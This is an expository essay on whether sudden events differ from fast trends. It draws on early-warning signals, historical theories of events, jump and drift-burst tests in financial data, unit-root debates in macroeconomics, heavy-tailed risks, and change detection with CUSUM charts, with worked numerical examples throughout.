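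The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in 2009 that signs like these could warn of an approaching tipping point. Researchers then looked for them in historical records of sudden changes, such as the ends of glacial periods. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed how this method can go wrong. They simulated populations that would normally stay near a stable size but would die out if they fell below a threshold. Conditions stayed constant, so no tipping point was approaching, but 266 populations still collapsed by chance.

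Boettiger and Hastings often found rising variance and autocorrelation in the data from just before these collapses. A population that reaches the threshold by chance has usually taken a series of steps in the same direction, which looks like slower recovery. A researcher who studied only the collapsed populations would have concluded that the warning signs worked.

The collapse of these populations does not show that the warning sign worked. Boettiger and Hastings argued that, at the moment of the forecast, a population in this position is still more likely to return to its stable size than to die out. A researcher who treats the collapses as proof confuses the chance of seeing the sign before a collapse with the chance of a collapse after seeing the sign. Suppose that 1% of lakes are close to a tipping point, and that the sign appears in 80% of those lakes and in 20% of the others. A lake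 that shows the sign then has about a 4% chance of being close to tipping. If half of all lakes were close, the chance would be 80%.

Fitting an explicit model of an approaching fold did better, with no false alarms in the 266 cases, though Boettiger and Hastings warned that this method might not be immune to the same bias. Their companion paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), found that variance and autocorrelation can be unreliable even when a fold is approaching. Lowering the alarm threshold to catch more collapses also produces more false alarms.

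More recent evidence is also discouraging. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) examined whether slower recovery of a hive's temperature could distinguish honey bee colonies that later collapsed from those that survived, and found that it gave no warning a beekeeper could use. The paper still treats such signs as evidence, whose value depends on how common collapses are and what else could produce the same pattern.

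A forecaster also has to know which kind of tipping to expect. Ashwin and colleagues pointed out that a chance collapse and rate-induced tipping can both happen without the resting state becoming less stable, so there is no reason to expect the usual warning signs. In their first example, slower recovery could give a warning if the drift sped up gradually, because at a drift of 0.9 the recovery rate has already fallen from 2 to about 0.63. If L stayed constant and then suddenly began to drift at 1.1, all the earlier data would show a recovery rate of 2, with no sign of the coming change.

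### Earthquakes and meteorites

In politics and history, too, a cause and its outcome can unfold at different speeds. The political scientist Pierson (2003) classified causal processes by whether the cause and the outcome are each quick or slow, and illustrated the four combinations with natural disasters.

| | Quick outcome | Slow outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick cause** | Tornado | Meteorite strike |
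| **Slow cause** | Earthquake | Global warming |

A tornado forms and does its damage quickly, while global warming develops and does its damage slowly. Other changes have causes and effects that differ in speed. Strain can build up in rock for centuries before an earthquake releases it in seconds. A large meteorite strikes in a moment, but the extinctions that follow can take far longer. An earthquake is therefore an event caused by a trend, while a meteorite strike is an event that can cause one. Viewing these processes on a different timescale wouldn't remove the mismatch, because cause and effect would speed up or slow down together.

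Pierson (2005), in *The Study of Policy Development*, took an example of a social earthquake from the sociologist Doug McAdam's history of the American civil rights movement. McAdam gave more weight to the decline of the cotton economy in the 25 years after 1925 than to famous events such as the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation and the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56. The decline weakened the interests opposed to black protest and drove migration that helped black churches, colleges and branches of the civil rights organisation NAACP to grow. By the mid-1950s the movement could organise on a large scale, and McAdam called the ruling and the boycott "capstones" to these slower processes.

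In 1953, a forecaster who followed only court rulings and protests would have had little to extrapolate. Trends in cotton, migration and church membership might have led a forecaster to expect a larger movement, but not to predict the year. McAdam started from a movement that succeeded, so his account also carries the risk that Boettiger and Hastings found in their simulations. Measuring how much warning such trends give would also require counting the places where they built up and no movement followed.

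Slow causes can also work in ways that don't involve thresholds. Some, such as changes in the age of a population, take a long time to add up. Others set off a chain of further causes, or create a small chance of change each year until the change eventually happens. Pierson mentioned all of these, and they call for different forecasts. A sudden change becomes more likely as a threshold gets closer, but if the yearly chance is constant, change is no more likely in the next year after 50 quiet years than after one.

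### Foam on the waves?

The French historian Fernand Braudel had a low opinion of events. His 1949 history of the Mediterranean begins with geography and climate, which hardly change, then moves on to the slow rhythms of societies and economies, and ends with politics and individual lives. Lee recounts in *Portrait of the Author as a Historian* that Braudel called these last subjects "surface disturbances, crests of foam". *Braudel, History, and Patterns* reports that he described their history as one of short, rapid and nervous oscillations. Braudel thus saw speed both as part of what made something an event and as a reason to think it shallow.

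He had personal reasons for holding this view, though they don't show that it is wrong. He wrote much of the first draft from memory in German prisoner-of-war camps, where news of the war came from enemy radio and newspapers. A London Review of Books review of his *Out of Italy* quotes his later account of how he coped: "Down with occurrences, especially vexing ones!"

The American historian William Sewell proposed almost the opposite. *Sewell on history* (2009) quotes his definition of events as "that relatively rare subclass of happenings that significantly transforms structures". By structures he meant the lasting patterns of social life, including the categories people use to make sense of it. On this definition, a battle that changes nothing isn't an event, however quick or dramatic.

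*A Theory of the Event* (Sewell, 2005) draws on the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins's study of Captain Cook in Hawaii. Cook arrived in January 1779, during a festival for the god Lono, and Sahlins argued that the Hawaiians received him as Lono. Cook left when the festival ended, as the god was supposed to, but a broken mast forced him to return. Relations turned hostile and the Hawaiians killed him. Kamehameha, who soon became king of the island of Hawaii, honoured Cook's memory and protected European traders. The guns, ships and advisers he gained from them helped him conquer the archipelago.

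Another anthropologist, Gananath Obeyesekere, denied that the Hawaiians took Cook for a god while he was alive and thought they had installed him as a chief. Sewell sided with Sahlins but pointed out that in both accounts the Hawaiians fitted Cook into their own categories. The brief visit became an event because of its effect on Hawaiian kingship, which took years to develop.

Sewell's best-known example is the taking of the Bastille, the Paris fortress that a crowd captured on 14 July 1789. In *Historical events as transformations of structures*, Sewell (1996) treated it as a sequence of occurrences that led to lasting changes, and accepted that a historian has to draw its boundary arbitrarily. The attack might have been only a riot in a more settled year, but in 1789 the king and the National Assembly were in an undecided struggle over who held sovereignty. Sewell argued that this struggle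 made it possible to interpret the violence as the will of the nation, in a passage quoted in *Storming the Bastille, and what makes an event revolutionary* (2015).

This defines an event by its causal role rather than its speed. It also means that an event can undermine a forecast based on earlier trends. *Three Temporalities* (Sewell, 1990) gives the example of French nobles, whose rank had been a great advantage but had become a danger by the Terror. In a model of who rose in French society, fitted to data from before 1789, the coefficient on noble birth would have had the wrong sign a few years later.

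Under Sewell's definition, people may have to wait years to find out whether something was an event. Pierson discussed the American tax reform of 1986, which was a surprising victory over special interests, but Congress largely undid it over the next two decades. Airline deregulation, also a surprise, lasted. Newspapers could have called both historic on the day, but by Sewell's standard only deregulation has a good claim to be an event. A forecaster can still use the definition by asking in advance whether a law will pass and, separately, whether it will still matter in ten years.

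Braudel and Sewell also disagree on a factual question, how often short events change slow structures. In the fold model, the answer depends on the state of the system. The resting state and the point of no return are 2√m apart. When m is 1, the gap is 2, and a disturbance of 0.5 dies out. When m has fallen to 0.04, the gap is 0.4, and the same disturbance pushes the system past the point of no return. A historian would therefore tend to agree with Braudel after studying only quiet years, and with Sewell after studying only collapses.

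## Can data tell a jump from a fast continuous change?

A share trades at $100 at ten o'clock and at $97 five minutes later. The price may have dropped by $3 in one step or passed through every cent in between, and the two readings are consistent with both. *Testing for jumps in a discretely observed process* (Aït-Sahalia and Jacod, 2009) points out that the same is true of any finite set of readings. Joining neighbouring readings with straight lines gives a path with no jumps, while holding each value constant until the next reading gives a path that moves only by jumps.

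Extra readings help only if we assume something about what happens between them. Suppose readings every second show the price falling by a cent or two at a time. A single $3 drop could still have happened between two readings if it reversed almost completely before the second, though hardly anyone would believe that it did.

Financial prices are a good place to look for jumps because exchanges record individual trades to the millisecond. Researchers usually assume that a price has three parts: a local trend (economists call it drift), random movement like Brownian motion, whose strength (the volatility) can vary, and jumps. As in the evolutionary data, shortening the interval Δ shrinks the trend's contribution in proportion to Δ and the random movement's in proportion to √Δ, but leaves a jump the same size. Researchers can use this difference to tell what kind of change took place.

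### Adding up fourth powers

Aït-Sahalia and Jacod's test raises every price change to the fourth power, adds the results, then does the same with prices sampled half as often. It divides the second sum by the first.

Suppose there are no jumps, the drift is negligible and the random movement has a constant variance of σ² per unit of time. A change over an interval Δ then has a variance of σ²Δ, and its fourth power averages 3σ⁴Δ². A period of length T contains T/Δ intervals, so the sum is about

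(T/Δ) × 3σ⁴Δ² = 3σ⁴TΔ

Doubling Δ doubles this sum, so the ratio is 2. If there is also one jump of size J, it contributes J⁴ however small Δ is, while the contribution from the ordinary changes shrinks towards zero. Both sums then approach J⁴, and the ratio approaches 1. Squares wouldn't work, because without jumps the sum of squares is about σ²T at either interval, so the ratio would be about 1 with or without a jump.

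As an example, take 100 five-minute periods in which the price typically moves by 0.1%, and add a fall of 1%. In one version the fall is instantaneous, and in the other it takes 30 seconds at a steady pace, all within one of the five-minute periods. The expected sums give these ratios:

| Intervals compared | Instantaneous fall | Fall over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 minutes | 1.08 | 1.08 |
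| 1 and 2 seconds | 1.00 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 seconds | 1.00 | 2.0 |

Both cases look like jumps in five-minute readings, but one-second readings clearly separate them. The ratio of 3.6 is above 2 because the fall is a steady trend at that scale. For a pure trend, doubling the interval halves the number of changes but doubles the size of each one. This multiplies the fourth power of each change by 16, so the ratio is 8. At still shorter intervals, random movement dominates again and the ratio settles at 2.

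The result applies only to the observed path. A price that didn't jump last year may still be able to jump, and the test gives no information about next year. The test also requires judgement, because the user has to choose five settings, including the power, the interval and the cut-off between ordinary movements and jumps, according to *High-Frequency Jump Tests* (2017). Statisticians still build on the ratio, for instance in *Adaptive Test for Jump* (2026).

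Noise in very fine price data is the more serious difficulty. Trades alternate between the slightly higher price that buyers pay and the slightly lower one that sellers receive, prices move in whole cents, and exchanges report some trades late or wrongly. These errors are equally large at every interval, so doubling the interval halves the number of changes without altering their size. Pure noise therefore gives a ratio of one half, which is neither of the values expected in the test. Because of this noise, many researchers settled for readings every five minutes, but at that interval a 30-second slide looks like a jump.

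### Most market jumps disappear on a closer look

Christensen, Oomen and Podolskij (2014), in *Fact or friction*, found a way to use all the trades. They averaged neighbouring prices to remove most of the noise, then measured how much of the variation in prices came from jumps by comparing two sums. The first adds up the squares of the price changes, so it includes any jumps. The second multiplies the size of each change by the size of the one before it and adds up the products. A jump usually sits next to an ordinary, small change, so it adds little to the second sum. With the right scaling, the difference between the sums is the contribution of jumps.

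They applied this to the 30 Dow Jones stocks, two index funds, and three exchange rates. The data ran from January 2007 to March 2011 and contained more than four billion observations.

| Share of price variation due to jumps | Every trade | Every 5 minutes | Every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 1.3% | 7.3% | 11.9% |
| Exchange rates | 0.4% | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| Share indexes | −1.3% | 3.9% | 8.5% |

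The true share can't be negative, so the −1.3% figure reflects measurement error around a value close to zero. Estimates from earlier decades, based on daily, weekly or monthly prices, were often 20% or more. Some of these were also high because the early models assumed constant volatility and could explain very large price changes only as jumps.

Christensen and colleagues also checked the jumps one by one. A standard test on five-minute data found an average of 178 jumps per stock, with an average size of 1.1%. They then searched the individual trades within each of those five-minute periods for the largest gap between consecutive prices. That gap averaged only 0.08%, so the price had usually moved the rest of the way in small steps.

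The best-known case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. In five-minute data on S&P 500 futures, the crash seems to contain several very large jumps. In trade-by-trade data, it is a violent but nearly continuous fall and recovery. The dollar-yen exchange rate behaved the same way after the Japanese earthquake of March 2011, during a sudden drop on 16 March and again when central banks intervened two days later.

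The three economists simulated an eight-hour trading day with no jumps but with volatility tripled for 15 minutes, to see how coarse data could create false jumps. The usual measures still attributed part of the day's price variation to jumps, and that share grew as the interval between readings lengthened.

These findings are the best evidence so far for the idea that an event is a fast trend, but Christensen and colleagues still found jumps when they ran the jump test on the smoothed trade data. There were 78 per stock, or about one every 15 trading days, with an average size of 0.34%. Some gaps between neighbouring prices were much larger, up to 5.4% for Travelers, an insurance company. The study used only regular trading hours, so it left out gaps between one day's closing price and the next day's opening price.

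When the price changes by 5.4% from one trade to the next, finer data can't show any traded prices in between, because there were none. This counts against the no-difference reading, which needs every apparent jump to have intermediate values. Traded prices always move in whole cents, so strictly they consist entirely of jumps, and the "continuous" price in these studies is an idealisation that nobody observes directly. But a $3 fall made of 300 one-cent steps is still very different from a $3 fall in one step, because someone watching the gradual fall could have sold on the way down.

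Investors may not be able to sell while a price is falling. A one-minute crash is effectively a jump for a trader who checks prices every hour, or for a pension fund that needs an afternoon to sell its holdings. During the yen's fall on 16 March 2011, the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened from its normal one or two hundredths of a yen to more than one yen. The price moved nearly continuously, but large trades were hardly possible at most of the values it passed through.

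### Flash crashes as very steep trends

High volatility can explain why coarse data contain false jumps, but it doesn't explain why a price in a flash crash keeps moving in the same direction. *The drift burst hypothesis* (Christensen, Oomen and Renò, 2020) suggested that flash crashes are very short, steep trends. Economists usually ignore drift over a few minutes because random movement is much larger. A share that gains 8% a year drifts up by about 0.03% per trading day, while its random daily movement might be 1%.

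In a drift burst, the trend speeds up as it approaches some moment τ. At time t its speed is proportional to

(τ − t)^(−α), with α between ½ and 1

The speed becomes infinite at τ, but the price doesn't jump, because the distance left to travel is proportional to (τ − t)^(1−α), which shrinks continuously to zero. If α is 0.75 and the burst lasts 16 minutes, half of the move happens in the last minute and a quarter in the last four seconds. Financial economists sometimes call a rapid, continuous move to a new level a "gradual jump", which is close to calling an event a fast trend. If the price reverses at τ and comes back, the result is a flash crash.

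The search for drift bursts in several years of prices for futures on shares, bonds, currencies and commodities found more than a thousand highly significant cases, about one a week, including the 2010 crash. Most moved the price by 0.25% to 2%, and a handful by 3% to 8%. At least two thirds of the bursts reversed direction, and over the next five minutes the price recovered about a fifth of the move on average. Extending the steep trend would therefore usually have predicted the wrong direction. Treating the burst as a jump to a new level would have given a better forecast, though on average still a poor one.

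A likely cause is a shortage of traders willing to take the other side. When many people want to sell at once, market makers, who buy and sell to keep trading going, buy only at a discount and profit as the price recovers. In S&P 500 futures, the recovery was indeed stronger after falls than after rises, and strongest after large falls with heavy trading.

Some drift bursts would be undetectable even in a perfect record of every price. In the model, volatility also explodes near τ, in proportion to (τ − t)^(−β), and the test can detect the trend only if α exceeds β by more than ½. Below that limit, random movement alone could have produced any path the trend produces. Christensen, Oomen and Renò simulated two crashes with β at 0.2, one with α at 0.65 and the other at 0.75. The two look much the same on a graph, but the test can detect the trend only in the second. Finer sampling can therefore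 separate a jump from continuous movement more easily than it can separate a short trend from chance.

### Many permanent shocks or one broken trend?

Statisticians estimate a country's output once a quarter, and for earlier periods once a year, so nobody can check whether a sudden fall in an annual series passed through intermediate values. Economists have instead argued about whether such changes last.

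Let g be the gap between output and a steady trend line, measured in per cent. A simple model is

g(t) = ρ g(t − 1) + e(t)

where e(t) is the new shock in year t. If ρ (rho) is 0.8, a fifth of any gap closes each year, and output returns to its trend. If ρ is exactly 1, the gap never tends to close. Each shock moves output to a new level, from which it then grows at its usual average rate. Economists say that such a series has a unit root, and it is a random walk with an upward drift.

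Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, argued that most American economic series behave in the second way. According to Stock and Watson (1988), in *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, Nelson and Plosser tested 14 annual series covering 60 to 100 years, including output, wages, prices and the money supply, and could rule out a unit root only for unemployment. On this reading, the economy's long-run path is average growth plus the accumulated effect of permanent shocks. Every year brings a small event with lasting effects, and an apparent change of trend is the sum of these events.

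Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, thought that a few large events had misled earlier researchers. Suppose output follows a steady trend, drops by 20% in one year, and then grows along a lower line parallel to the old one. If a single straight line is fitted to the whole period, output will stay above or below it for many years at a time. Gaps that last so long look like permanent shocks. Perron showed that the standard tests can't rule out a unit root in such a series, even with unlimited data.

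Perron therefore allowed for one break in each trend. In Nelson and Plosser's series, the break was a drop in level at the 1929 crash. In quarterly output after the Second World War, it was a change of slope at the 1973 oil price shock, after which growth was slower. (The same choice between a change in level and a change of slope comes up in the dispute over AI test scores in 2026.) With these breaks, he could reject the unit root for 11 of the 14 annual series and for quarterly output. He concluded that only these two events had lasting effects and all other fluctuations were temporary departures from a steady trend.

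This conclusion depends on treating 1929 and 1973 as outside interruptions, separate from whatever causes ordinary good and bad years. Zivot and Andrews (1990), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected that Perron had chosen the dates after seeing the data. If a researcher tried 50 dates, each with an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 92%. Results for neighbouring years are strongly related, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Perron didn't try 50 dates, but he knew which years had preceded a slump or a slowdown, which has a similar effect.

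Zivot and Andrews had the test search for the break date most favourable to rejecting a unit root, and required stronger evidence to make up for the search. They found weaker evidence against a unit root than Perron had for many of the series, but stronger evidence for several others, including industrial production and real output. Their results therefore weakened Perron's general conclusion but did not restore Nelson and Plosser's.

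Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit-Root and Trend-Break Hypotheses*, also treated the break date as unknown and examined the post-war output of seven rich countries. Only Japan's output fitted a steady trend with a break better than a unit root. In three of the countries, output looked like a random walk whose average growth had fallen in the early 1970s. This combines the two accounts, since shocks are permanent and the trend also breaks. Zivot and Andrews's test excludes this combination because it allows a break only if there is no unit root, as Carrion-i-Silvestre, Kim and Perron (2007) noted in *GLS-based unit root tests with multiple structural breaks*. A series that fails the test might therefore have both a unit root and a break.

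None of these results shows whether the change in 1973 took a month or three years. Researchers normally have to assume an answer before they start. For example, *Unit Root Tests with a Breakpoint*, from the manual for the widely used statistics program EViews, describes tests for immediate breaks and tests for gradual ones, and the user has to choose between them.

### The same past, different forecasts

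Suppose that a recession has left output 10% below its old trend line, and that a typical yearly shock is 3%. One forecaster believes that output returns to the line with ρ at 0.8, and another believes that it follows a random walk. They would make these forecasts:

| Years ahead | Expected gap, steady trend | Expected gap, random walk | Typical error, steady trend | Typical error, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
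| 1 | 8% | 10% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 10% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| 25 | 0% | 10% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

The two models' forecasts for next year differ by only two percentage points, which is less than a typical shock. In most years output is much closer to its trend and the forecasts differ even less, so both models can fit the same past. Their forecasts diverge over decades, but a century of data contains only four separate 25-year periods in which to compare them. Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, found that for many American series the two models implied very different effects of a shock, yet the usual tests could not distinguish them.

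Stock and Watson made two steady-trend forecasts of American output per person in 1987, one by extending its growth in the 1950s and the other by extending its faster growth in the 1960s. The forecasts were far apart, neither was close to the actual figure, and their margins of error were much too narrow. A random walk would have given wider margins and would not have assumed that output must return to an earlier trend. But Stock and Watson warned that "one economist's 'trend' can be another's 'cycle'" without a precise definition, and that no finite series can prove that output has a unit root.

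Perron's account can explain the failure by the slowdown in growth after 1973, but a forecaster in 1970 didn't know a break was coming. Forecasting with a broken trend therefore requires estimating the chance of another break. Suppose breaks arrive at random about once every 50 years, and each one permanently raises or lowers output by 20%. Over 25 years, the variance from breaks is half of 20², or 200. Ordinary fluctuations add 25, which brings the total to 225 and the typical error to 15%, the same as for the random walk.

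The two forecasts would still be very different. With the random walk, errors of all sizes up to about 15% are common. With the broken trend, there is a 61% chance of no break, in which case the typical error is only 5%. There is a 39% chance of at least one break, which usually leaves the forecast wrong by around 20% or more. A century of data would contain about two such breaks, too few to estimate reliably how often they happen.

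## When does the distinction change a forecast or a decision?

To allow for breaks in a country's output, a forecaster has to estimate how often they happen and how large they are, as forecasters usually do for wars and earthquakes. For a trend, a forecaster estimates a rate v and expects a change of vH over the next H years. For events, the forecaster estimates the expected number per year, λ, and their average size, m, and expects a total change of λmH. If v equals λm, the two methods predict the same average change. Someone who needs only that average can ignore the distinction, as the practical reading recommends, but most decisions also depend on how far the outcome might be from the average.

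### A hundred small steps or one large one

Suppose a quantity rises only in steps, which arrive at random but at a constant average rate. Compare an average of 100 steps of 0.1 per decade with an average of one step of 10. The expected rise over a decade is 10 in both cases. For steps of equal size, the variance of the total rise is the expected number of steps times the square of their size. The variance is therefore 100 × 0.1² = 1 for the small steps and 1 × 10² = 100 for the large ones, so the standard deviations are 1 and 10.

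| | About 100 steps of 0.1 | About one step of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rise in ten years | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of no rise in ten years | practically 0 | 37% |
| Chance of a rise above 15 in ten years | about 1 in a million | 26% |
| Chance of no rise in one year | about 1 in 22,000 | 90% |

If the quantity were a water level, a wall 15 units high would almost certainly keep the water out for the decade if the steps were small, but water would come over it in about one decade out of four if they were large.

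The small steps are events, but their total behaves like a trend of 1 a year. The total of the large steps would too, over a long enough period. If N steps are expected, the standard deviation of the total is 1/√N of its expected value, or 10% for 100 steps. In 1,000 years, about 100 large steps would arrive and the total would be 1,000, give or take 100. The large-step process is the small-step process with time and step size both multiplied by 100. The slogan that an event is a fast trend is therefore literally true of these two processes, but ten years is too short for the large steps to average out, so the difference still matters to someone planning for the next decade.

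A flat record is also stronger evidence that a process has stopped when its steps are small than when they are large. Suppose a forecaster initially sees a 10% chance that the process has stopped for good. With small steps, one year without a rise increases that chance to more than 99.9%, because a flat year would otherwise be very rare. With large steps, one flat year increases it only to 11%, and ten flat years only to 23%. A forecaster who mistakes the large-step process for a trend will conclude after a flat year or two that it has stopped.

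Quiet years can make a bad forecaster look good. With large steps, a forecaster who predicts no change every year will miss by 1 on average, while one who predicts the true average rise of 1 will miss by about 1.8. The first is exactly right in nine years out of ten but predicts none of the 10 units expected per decade. Squaring the misses before averaging gives more weight to the rare large ones and puts the second forecaster slightly ahead, with an average squared miss of 10 against 11.

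Warehouse managers have this problem with spare parts, which may sell in batches with empty months in between. A common forecasting method, exponential smoothing, uses a weighted average of past sales in which the latest month counts most. According to *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Renewal Processes* (2020), Croston pointed out that the method's forecasts are therefore highest just after a sale and lowest just before the next one. For example, a part that sells ten units every tenth month averages one unit a month. If the latest month has a weight of 20%, the forecast is 2.2 units a month just after a sale and falls to 0.3 just before the next.

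Croston proposed smoothing the size of the sales and the interval between them separately. In the example, this gives a size of ten units, an interval of ten months and a steady forecast of one unit a month. But both estimates change only when something sells. If customers abandon the part, the forecast stays at one unit a month for ever, so the manager still has to judge whether demand has stopped.

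### When one step outweighs the rest

Real steps vary in size, so counting them can mislead. Suppose that about 100 steps still arrive per decade and their average size is still 0.1, but 99% of them measure 0.05 and 1% measure 5.05. The expected rise is still 10, and about half of it comes from the one large step in an average decade. The standard deviation is now about 5. In 37% of decades, no large step arrives, and the record shows a steady rise of half a unit a year, with no sign that a large step is possible.

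Dividing the number of steps, N, by 1 + c² corrects for this, where c is the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by their average. The total has the same relative spread as a total of N/(1 + c²) equal steps. Here c² is about 25, so these 100 steps are about as hard to forecast as four equal ones.

Wars are far more uneven. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) covers 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. One began every 1.91 years on average, with gaps of up to 18 years. The smallest caused 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, and the Second World War caused 16.6 million. At the average frequency, wars of the minimum size would take about 32,000 years to kill as many people. No war has reached that scale since 1945, but models in which the risk of war never changes can also produce such a long quiet period. The quiet period would have to last at least another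 century to count as a statistically significant trend.

With such uneven sizes, a very large total usually comes from one very large step. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) calls this the principle of a single big jump. If two steps each have a chance of x^(−1.5) of exceeding any size x above 1, the chance that at least one exceeds 100 is about 0.2%, and the chance that both exceed 50 is 250 times smaller. But if two steps follow a bell curve and add up to six standard deviations, each has probably contributed about three. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) checked the principle numerically by comparing sums of many uneven steps with the largest step in each sum.

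The exponent in that example, 1.5, is called the tail exponent, and it determines how reliable an average of past steps is. In *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field by many specialists, Pasquale Cirillo explains that if the exponent is 1 or less, the steps have no finite average to estimate. Between 1 and 2, an average exists, but estimates of it improve very slowly as data accumulates. Making the error in an average ten times smaller normally takes 100 times as much data, but it takes 1,000 times as much with an exponent of 1.5 and 100 billion times as much with an exponent of 1.1. Cirillo cites a cautious rule of thumb from Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, that anything with an exponent of 2.5 or less is practically unpredictable. In the worst cases, he recommends studying the risk of extreme outcomes instead of making ordinary forecasts.

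### Why forecasts fail after a shift in level

An event can make forecasts less accurate long after it is over. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued since the 1990s that when forecasts turn out much worse than a model's past record suggested, the usual reason is a shift in the average level around which the quantity being forecast moves. Leaving out an influence that averages zero does less harm, as does a change in the model's coefficients that keeps the average the same. These faults make forecasts less precise, but not wrong in the same direction year after year.

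Suppose an economist uses the earlier model, in which output closes a fifth of any gap each year, and output is an index with a normal level of 100. The normal level then drops to 90. Without random shocks, output falls from 100 to 98, 96.4 and 95.1 over the next three years, and continues towards 90. The model's year-ahead forecasts for those three years are 100, 98.4 and 97.1. Each forecast is 2 too high because it is still based on a return to 100.

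The normal level made a true jump in this example, but output has a transition time of about ten years, so an event in the cause appears as a trend in the data. Extending the first year's fall of 2 as an ordinary trend would also be a mistake, because it would put output at 80 after ten years, when it is about 91.

Clements and Hendry tested several remedies with their colleagues. One is to add the model's latest error to its next forecast. In the example, the corrected model misses by 2 in the first year and is right on average from then on. Another remedy is to forecast changes instead of levels, so the old average drops out. A forecaster can also average the predictions of several models, which may go wrong in different ways.

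Clements and Hendry compare such corrections to insurance, because they make forecasts less accurate when no shift has happened. If random shocks have a standard deviation of σ, the original model's typical error without a shift is σ. Adding the latest error to the forecast brings in a second shock with the same standard deviation, which raises the typical error to σ√2, about 41% more. After a shift, the original model also has a persistent error of size b, so its mean squared error is σ² + b², compared with 2σ² for the corrected model. The correction is therefore worth making only if b is larger than σ.

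They tried this on British data from the recession of 2008–09. Models of output growth based on data from 1958 to 2007 made large errors, while corrected versions of the same models avoided significant failure. One of the worst models became one of the best after correction. Unemployment was easier to forecast. Output fell by 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, in line with a long-standing relationship between unemployment, interest rates and growth. The corrections didn't improve the unemployment forecasts, and in 2010 they made them worse. In 1944–49 and 1975–80, when the level of unemployment did shift, methods that adapt quickly beat the ordinary models.

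None of these remedies helps before the first miss. Just after it, the forecaster has only one unusual reading, which might be a measurement error or a shift to a new level. The next reading should return to normal after an error but stay at the new level after a shift, so the right correction in one case makes the forecast worse in the other.

### How soon would anyone notice?

Engineers who monitor factories have long had to separate real changes from noise. One of their standard tools is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. After each reading, the engineer takes the amount by which it exceeds the normal level, subtracts a fixed allowance and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero:

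C(i) = max(0, C(i − 1) + y(i) − k)

Here y(i) is the excess in reading i and k is the allowance, both in units of the standard deviation of the noise. An alarm sounds when C exceeds a limit h, and a second total detects falls in the same way. The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares a cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5 to the simpler rule of sounding an alarm when any single reading is more than three standard deviations from normal.

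| Size of step | Readings until alarm, cumulative sum | Readings until alarm, single-reading rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| No change (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |

*Average number of readings.*

The single-reading rule is slightly faster for a large step but four times slower for a step of 1. According to the chapter, factories often use both rules.

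Now suppose that the level rises by 0.1 with each reading. Ignoring noise, the first five readings don't exceed the allowance. The sixth adds 0.1 to the total, the seventh adds 0.2, and the total passes 5 at the fifteenth reading. Noise makes little difference to this figure. In a table that Knoth (2024), in *Statistical Process Control*, reproduces for users of a statistics program, the average delay is 14.7 readings, with the same allowance and a slightly higher alarm limit of 5.62. The table also covers faster and slower drifts:

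| Rise per reading | Readings until alarm | Level at the alarm | Readings left before the level reaches 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61.8 | 0.6 | 238 |
| 0.1 | 14.7 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.8 | less than 1 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | none |

A slow drift takes longer to detect than a sudden step, but less has changed by the time the alarm sounds. A step of 3 sets off the alarm within three readings on average, and by then the whole change has already happened.

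Designers choose a detector according to the kind of change they expect. Zou, Liu and Wang (2009), in *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes subject to drifts*, noted that research has concentrated on detecting steps, although drifts are common in industry. They compared five detectors on drifts and found that, when false alarms had to be very rare, the best overall was one designed for a linear trend.

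### Is there time to respond?

Suppose the readings in the last example are monthly, the level rises by 0.1 a month, and damage begins when it reaches 3. The alarm sounds after about 15 months and the damage begins after 30, which leaves about 15 months to act. A company that needs six months can prevent the damage, but a ministry that needs two years can't. If the level had jumped straight to 3, neither could have prevented it. The slow rise therefore helps the company, but it helps the ministry only if the ministry starts work before the alarm.

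If a steep continuous change is over before anyone can respond, it might as well be a true jump, as commenters on *Continuity Assumptions*, an online essay about AI, also argued. Comparing the transition time with the response time is therefore a good first check. A more exact check compares the response time with the time from the first detectable sign to the start of damage, which may be only a small part of the transition.

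The test can change a decision even if the probability of the change stays the same. Suppose a change has a 10% chance of happening each year and would cause damage of 50, and protection against it costs 2 a year. If the change would happen too fast to respond to, the owner has to buy protection beforehand. The protection prevents an average loss of 5 a year, so it is worth buying every year. If the change would be slow enough to respond to, the owner can wait and pay only in a year when it begins, which costs an average of 0.2 a year. Waiting is risky, though, because the price of protection may rise when everyone wants it at once.

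A similar test can be stated exactly in finance. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes showed that the seller can cancel the risk by holding the right number of shares and adjusting it as the price moves. Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, pointed out that this hedge depends on the price moving continuously. If it does, the remaining risk shrinks towards zero as the seller adjusts the hedge more often, but if the price can jump, some risk remains even with continuous trading.

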